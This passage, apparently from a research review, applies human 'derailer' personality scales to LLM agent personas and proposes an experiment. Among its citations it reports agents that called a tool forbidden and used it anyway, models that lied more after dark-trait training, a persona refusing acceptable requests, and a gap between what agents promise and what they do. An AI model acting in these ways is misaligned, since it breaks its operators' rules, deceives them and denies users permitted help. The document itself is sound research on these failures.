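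In a second experiment, the strong persona faded over 18-turn conversations with a partner who only asked neutral questions. Ratings of the persona fell from 17.5 at turn 6 to 14.0 at turn 18, while the models' ratings of their own symptoms hardly changed (28.2 and 28.4). Since the mild persona stayed near zero, the gap between the two shrank by about a fifth. GPT-5.1's strong persona lost 5.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's lost 1.6. The conversations involved no stressor, and they may have drifted to topics that gave the persona less chance to show.

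Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PTCBench*, instead varied the situation, giving models a Big Five questionnaire before and after telling them where they were and what was happening in their lives. GPT-4o-mini also took the questionnaire with assigned personalities. When the prompt mentioned a divorce, its neuroticism score fell from 55.1 to about 52.5 out of 60 with a high-neuroticism personality and rose from 13.5 to about 19.7 with a low-neuroticism one.

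The high scorer stayed well above the low scorer, so the trait was stable in that sense. But if stress brings out derailers, it should widen the gap between the two scorers, and the gap narrowed from 42 points to 33. Part of the narrowing was unavoidable because a score of 55 has little room to rise. The prompt also included the model's earlier scores and a statement that the situation "might subtly influence" its reactions, which encourages a change. Apart from some exam questions on one model, the study measured only questionnaire answers.

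The software around a model seems to matter too. When GPT-4o-mini answered directly, its conscientiousness score fell by about 2 points in some of the places Yu and colleagues described. When it ran inside AutoGen, a framework for building agents, the score fell by nearly 20 points in several places. A developer who tests a persona in a chat window may therefore learn little about the finished agent.

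Records of real work provide a better test of whether agents have traits. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, analysed 27,803 runs by 80 models and adjusted for differences between tasks and between the software the agents ran in. They looked for measures that were repeatable within a task, consistent across tasks and different between models. Of 107 measures of language, 48 met all three criteria, compared with 31 of 211 measures of action. Stable traits were therefore more common in agents' language than in their actions, which fits the view that personas mostly change how agents write. However, another language model labelled the actions, and its errors would make them look less stable than they are.

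These traits belong to the models, since the study didn't compare personas. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, was among the models that most often stated a plan before acting, and GPT-5.1 was among those that did so least. A developer has more reason to expect a stable trait from the choice of model than from a persona's wording.

### Strengths in excess

Agents can overdo a strength. In the foraging game, agents told to lean toward the safer option avoided risk entirely, and the "seasoned professional" persona made a model refuse too many acceptable requests. But derailers are useful under ordinary conditions, and both of these problems appeared without added stress, so they look more like the result of badly calibrated instructions.

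Developers may also have little room to exaggerate the traits they value most. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) tested nine traits that help agents finish tasks, such as resourcefulness, adaptability and goal orientation, by adding directions to models' internal activity. These traits were hard to strengthen, probably because training already optimises models for them. This could explain why Fitz and colleagues' highly conscientious persona barely changed accuracy.

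*From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) found a similar asymmetry. Steering a model towards low conscientiousness cut its score on a teamwork test from 0.61 to 0.43, but steering it towards high conscientiousness raised the score only to 0.63. If too much conscientiousness were harmful, the score would eventually fall, but the published figures cover only one increase. Both studies steered models by changing their internal activity, so persona prompts may have different effects.

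### Self-monitoring that weakens

The analogy is weakest on self-monitoring. In the Hogans' account, the trait is permanent but the self-monitoring that restrains it wears off, so a tired manager shows more of the trait. An agent's persona is an instruction, so if its influence weakens, the model's default character should return. The ADHD personas changed in this direction. Long, hard work might then make a "bold" agent less bold.

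Agents do have restraints that could weaken, such as safety training and rules in the prompt. If those faded faster than the persona, the agent would behave more like a tired manager. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied whether long work sessions change a model's default character. They collected 57 real sessions of people working with an agent, mostly on programming. At several points in a session, they copied it and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless text of equal length.

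In one long session, 17 of 23 models answered in a noticeably less assistant-like way, for instance by naming a favourite language instead of saying they had no preferences. Fatigue would grow during a session and ease after a break, but this change was already present a tenth of the way through the sessions and then declined slightly. The closest thing to a break is compaction, in which software replaces a long history with a summary. Across 169 compactions, the average change was close to zero.

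The size of the effect is uncertain, because ratings by judges from five model families differed even on its direction across the larger set of sessions. It did cause a practical problem after the first session, when four Anthropic models more often broke an instruction to output a single command with no introduction. A short reminder about format and identity restored compliance, but for other formats an unrelated exchange with the same structure worked just as well.

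What an agent reads may matter more than how long it works. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity over conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the Assistant character when the subject was coding or writing, and moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or AI self-awareness. So a page of angry messages or failed tests may be an agent's equivalent of a stressful week, and it can affect the model as soon as the model reads it.

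### Observers and a comparison group

Derailer researchers ask colleagues to rate managers because people are poor judges of their own failures. Using observers' ratings carries over well to agents. Zhao and colleagues compared models' questionnaire answers with their conduct in real tasks and found that self-rated extraversion had almost no relationship to how energetically a model wrote (a correlation of .07). An agent's log also records every action it took, so observers don't have to rely on memory.

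Someone still has to interpret the log. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues checked their language model raters against five psychologists on 20 descriptions, and the average ratings agreed closely. But the raters agreed less with one another as the conversations went on, and the coefficient fell from .83 at turn 6 to .69 at turn 18. Where possible, researchers should count failures that need no judgement, such as a missed deadline or a call to a forbidden tool.

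Finding a comparison group is harder. A high HDS score means high compared with other people, and it isn't obvious what a "cautious" agent should be compared with. A developer choosing a model could compare it with the 80 models in Zhao and colleagues' study, although models from the same company tend to be alike. A persona is better compared with many other personas on the same model, such as the 275 characters that Shah and colleagues wrote.

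Repeated runs of one agent are not a substitute for a population. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tried to reproduce the false consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others share their preferences. The "others" were further runs of the same model, which mostly gave the same answer, so the model underestimated agreement by 4 to 19 points and the human effect appeared reversed. Similarly, a thousand runs of one cautious agent show how reliably its prompt works, but not how cautious agents differ from one another.

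### Six derailers as hypotheses

The table lists predictions about agents based on six HDS scales. "Supported" means that an experiment found the failure with a persona that didn't simply tell the agent to fail that way. No experiment has established for any of the six that the stressor made the persona's effect larger, so "supported" doesn't imply that it did.

| Derailer | Predicted failure in an agent | Status | Closest evidence |
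|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent | Over-checks under a deadline | Untested | Fitz and colleagues' conscientious persona barely changed accuracy, but their questions had no deadline |
| Dutiful | Gives in during a conflict | Supported in most small models | Shah and colleagues found it in eight of the nine models that told the characters apart; *The Personality Illusion* found no overall effect |
| Cautious | Fails to act when the situation is ambiguous | Supported in one simulation | Bai and colleagues' avoidant chair, described by traits alone, ordered tests first in 82.5% of runs, against 42% with no persona |
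| Bold | Claims more than it knows | Untested | Fitz and colleagues' extraverted persona gave more false answers, but they didn't measure its confidence |
| Leisurely | Agrees, then doesn't comply | Untested | Sehwag and colleagues' agents said a tool was forbidden and used it anyway, without such a persona |
| Mischievous | Bends rules | Untested with prompts | Lulla and colleagues' models lied more after training on dark traits |

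None of the six is clearly contradicted, but few experiments could have contradicted them. The evidence for Dutiful also depends on the model and the material. Bose told models that they were warm, cooperative and valued group harmony, and then showed them a group that unanimously gave a wrong answer. The prompt also named the experiment, Solomon Asch's famous conformity study. Llama 3.3 70B followed the group in 46% of trials when the task was Asch's line comparison, but in only 4% when the task used invented symbols. GPT-OSS-120B followed the group in 97% and 86% of trials, respectively. Much of Llama's apparent conformity may therefore have been recall of a well-known result.

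Giving in may not be specific to agreeableness. In Han and colleagues' small ranking experiment, the share of agreements was 40% with low extraversion and 80% with high extraversion, twice the increase from agreeableness.

The Leisurely derailer is hard to test because agents often say one thing and do another even without a persona. To show an effect, researchers would have to measure both what agents promise and what they do, and find a wider gap with a Leisurely persona than without one.

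The human evidence for the six is uneven too. In Boudreaux and colleagues' data, the highest correlation with any kind of misconduct was .27 for Leisurely scores, .24 for Mischievous, .21 for Cautious, .14 for Bold, .08 for Dutiful and .06 for Diligent. Their study, the largest recent one on the HDS, therefore gives little support to Dutiful and Diligent, two of the derailers that are easiest to imagine in an agent. It isn't evidence against them either, because the harm they do isn't misconduct.

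### An experiment that could decide the matter

Each persona prompt would have to describe a disposition without naming the failure. For Diligent, the prompt could say that the agent takes pride in its work and hates being wrong, without mentioning checking. People who don't know the hypothesis could read each prompt and list the actions it asks for, and the researchers would rewrite any prompt whose list included the predicted failure. Bose acknowledges this problem with a persona described as "comfortable disagreeing with others", which never or almost never followed the group.

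Each persona needs a control of the same length and style but unrelated to the task, such as a description of the agent's hobbies. Researchers should then run a pilot and discard persona wordings that are too strong. In another of Bose's experiments, a colleague asked the agent for a costly favour, sometimes after doing the agent a favour first. The agreeable persona always complied and the disagreeable one almost never did, whether or not the colleague had helped. When failure rates are that close to 0% or 100%, no stressor can reveal an interaction with the persona. Ideally, in calm conditions, a persona fails about as often as its control.

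The stressors should come in several strengths, because a derailer's effect should grow as pressure rises. In *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), for example, a simulated user applied pressure at three strengths over three turns, while in a neutral control the user just repeated the request. For some questions, the study used each strength in a separate one-turn conversation, which separates the effect of a message's strength from the effect of repetition. A deadline could also vary in strength if it were a limit on the number of actions that left room for all the useful checks, most of them, or half.

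Every task should have a version in which the persona's habit is right and one in which it is wrong. In another part of *Correction or Manipulation?*, a user asked a customer service agent to change an email address, which company policy allowed only after valid verification. The agent could err by giving in without verification or by refusing a user who had provided it. Counting both errors prevents a persona from looking safe just because it refuses everything. The tasks should use invented content so that the models can't rely on what they have read about famous experiments.

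Before the first run, the researchers should register which persona they expect to fail, how, and under which stressor, as well as where they expect no effect. If the derailer account is right, the Diligent persona should fail more often under a deadline than when a user disagrees. Equal failure rates would give the account little support.

The researchers would develop the personas on two or three models and one set of tasks, then test the predictions on other models and tasks. If the predicted failures grew with pressure in most of the new models, that would support the view that an agent given a persona also takes on the character's weaknesses. If the personas changed the agents' messages but not their failures, it would be more plausible that the task determines how agents fail. If persona and pressure did interact, but differently in different models, developers would have to test each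 model separately.

### How many runs it would need

Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting persona A's 15-point interaction from the invented example, with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of independent runs in each of the four conditions is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.65] / 0.15² ≈ 198

The sample size calculation uses a 5% significance level and 80% power. It adds up the variance of a single run in each of the four conditions, assuming failure rates of 10% and 20% without the persona and 10% and 35% with it. The experiment would need 198 runs per condition, or 792 in total. Detecting an interaction half as large would take about 750 runs per condition, or 3,000 in total.

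Runs that share a scenario are not independent, so repeating them helps less than it seems to. Suppose the true interaction averages 15 points but varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 30, an invented but plausible figure. Reaching 80% power would require a standard error of no more than about 5.4 points. With 24 scenarios, the number Kang and colleagues used for each kind of pressure, the variation between scenarios alone gives a standard error of 30/√24, or 6.1 points, which no number of repeats can reduce. An experiment with 81 scenarios, each run four times per condition (324 runs per condition), would have enough power.

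Testing six derailers also creates six chances of a false positive. Dividing the 5% significance level by six corrects for this but raises the requirement to about 125 scenarios and 500 runs per condition. Testing six personas and their controls, each in calm and stressful versions of the tasks, would then take 12,000 runs on one model and 60,000 on five. Bogdanov and colleagues ran their marshmallow test more times than that, so this many runs is feasible, but realistic agent tasks take more steps and cost more to run than a choice between waiting and eating.
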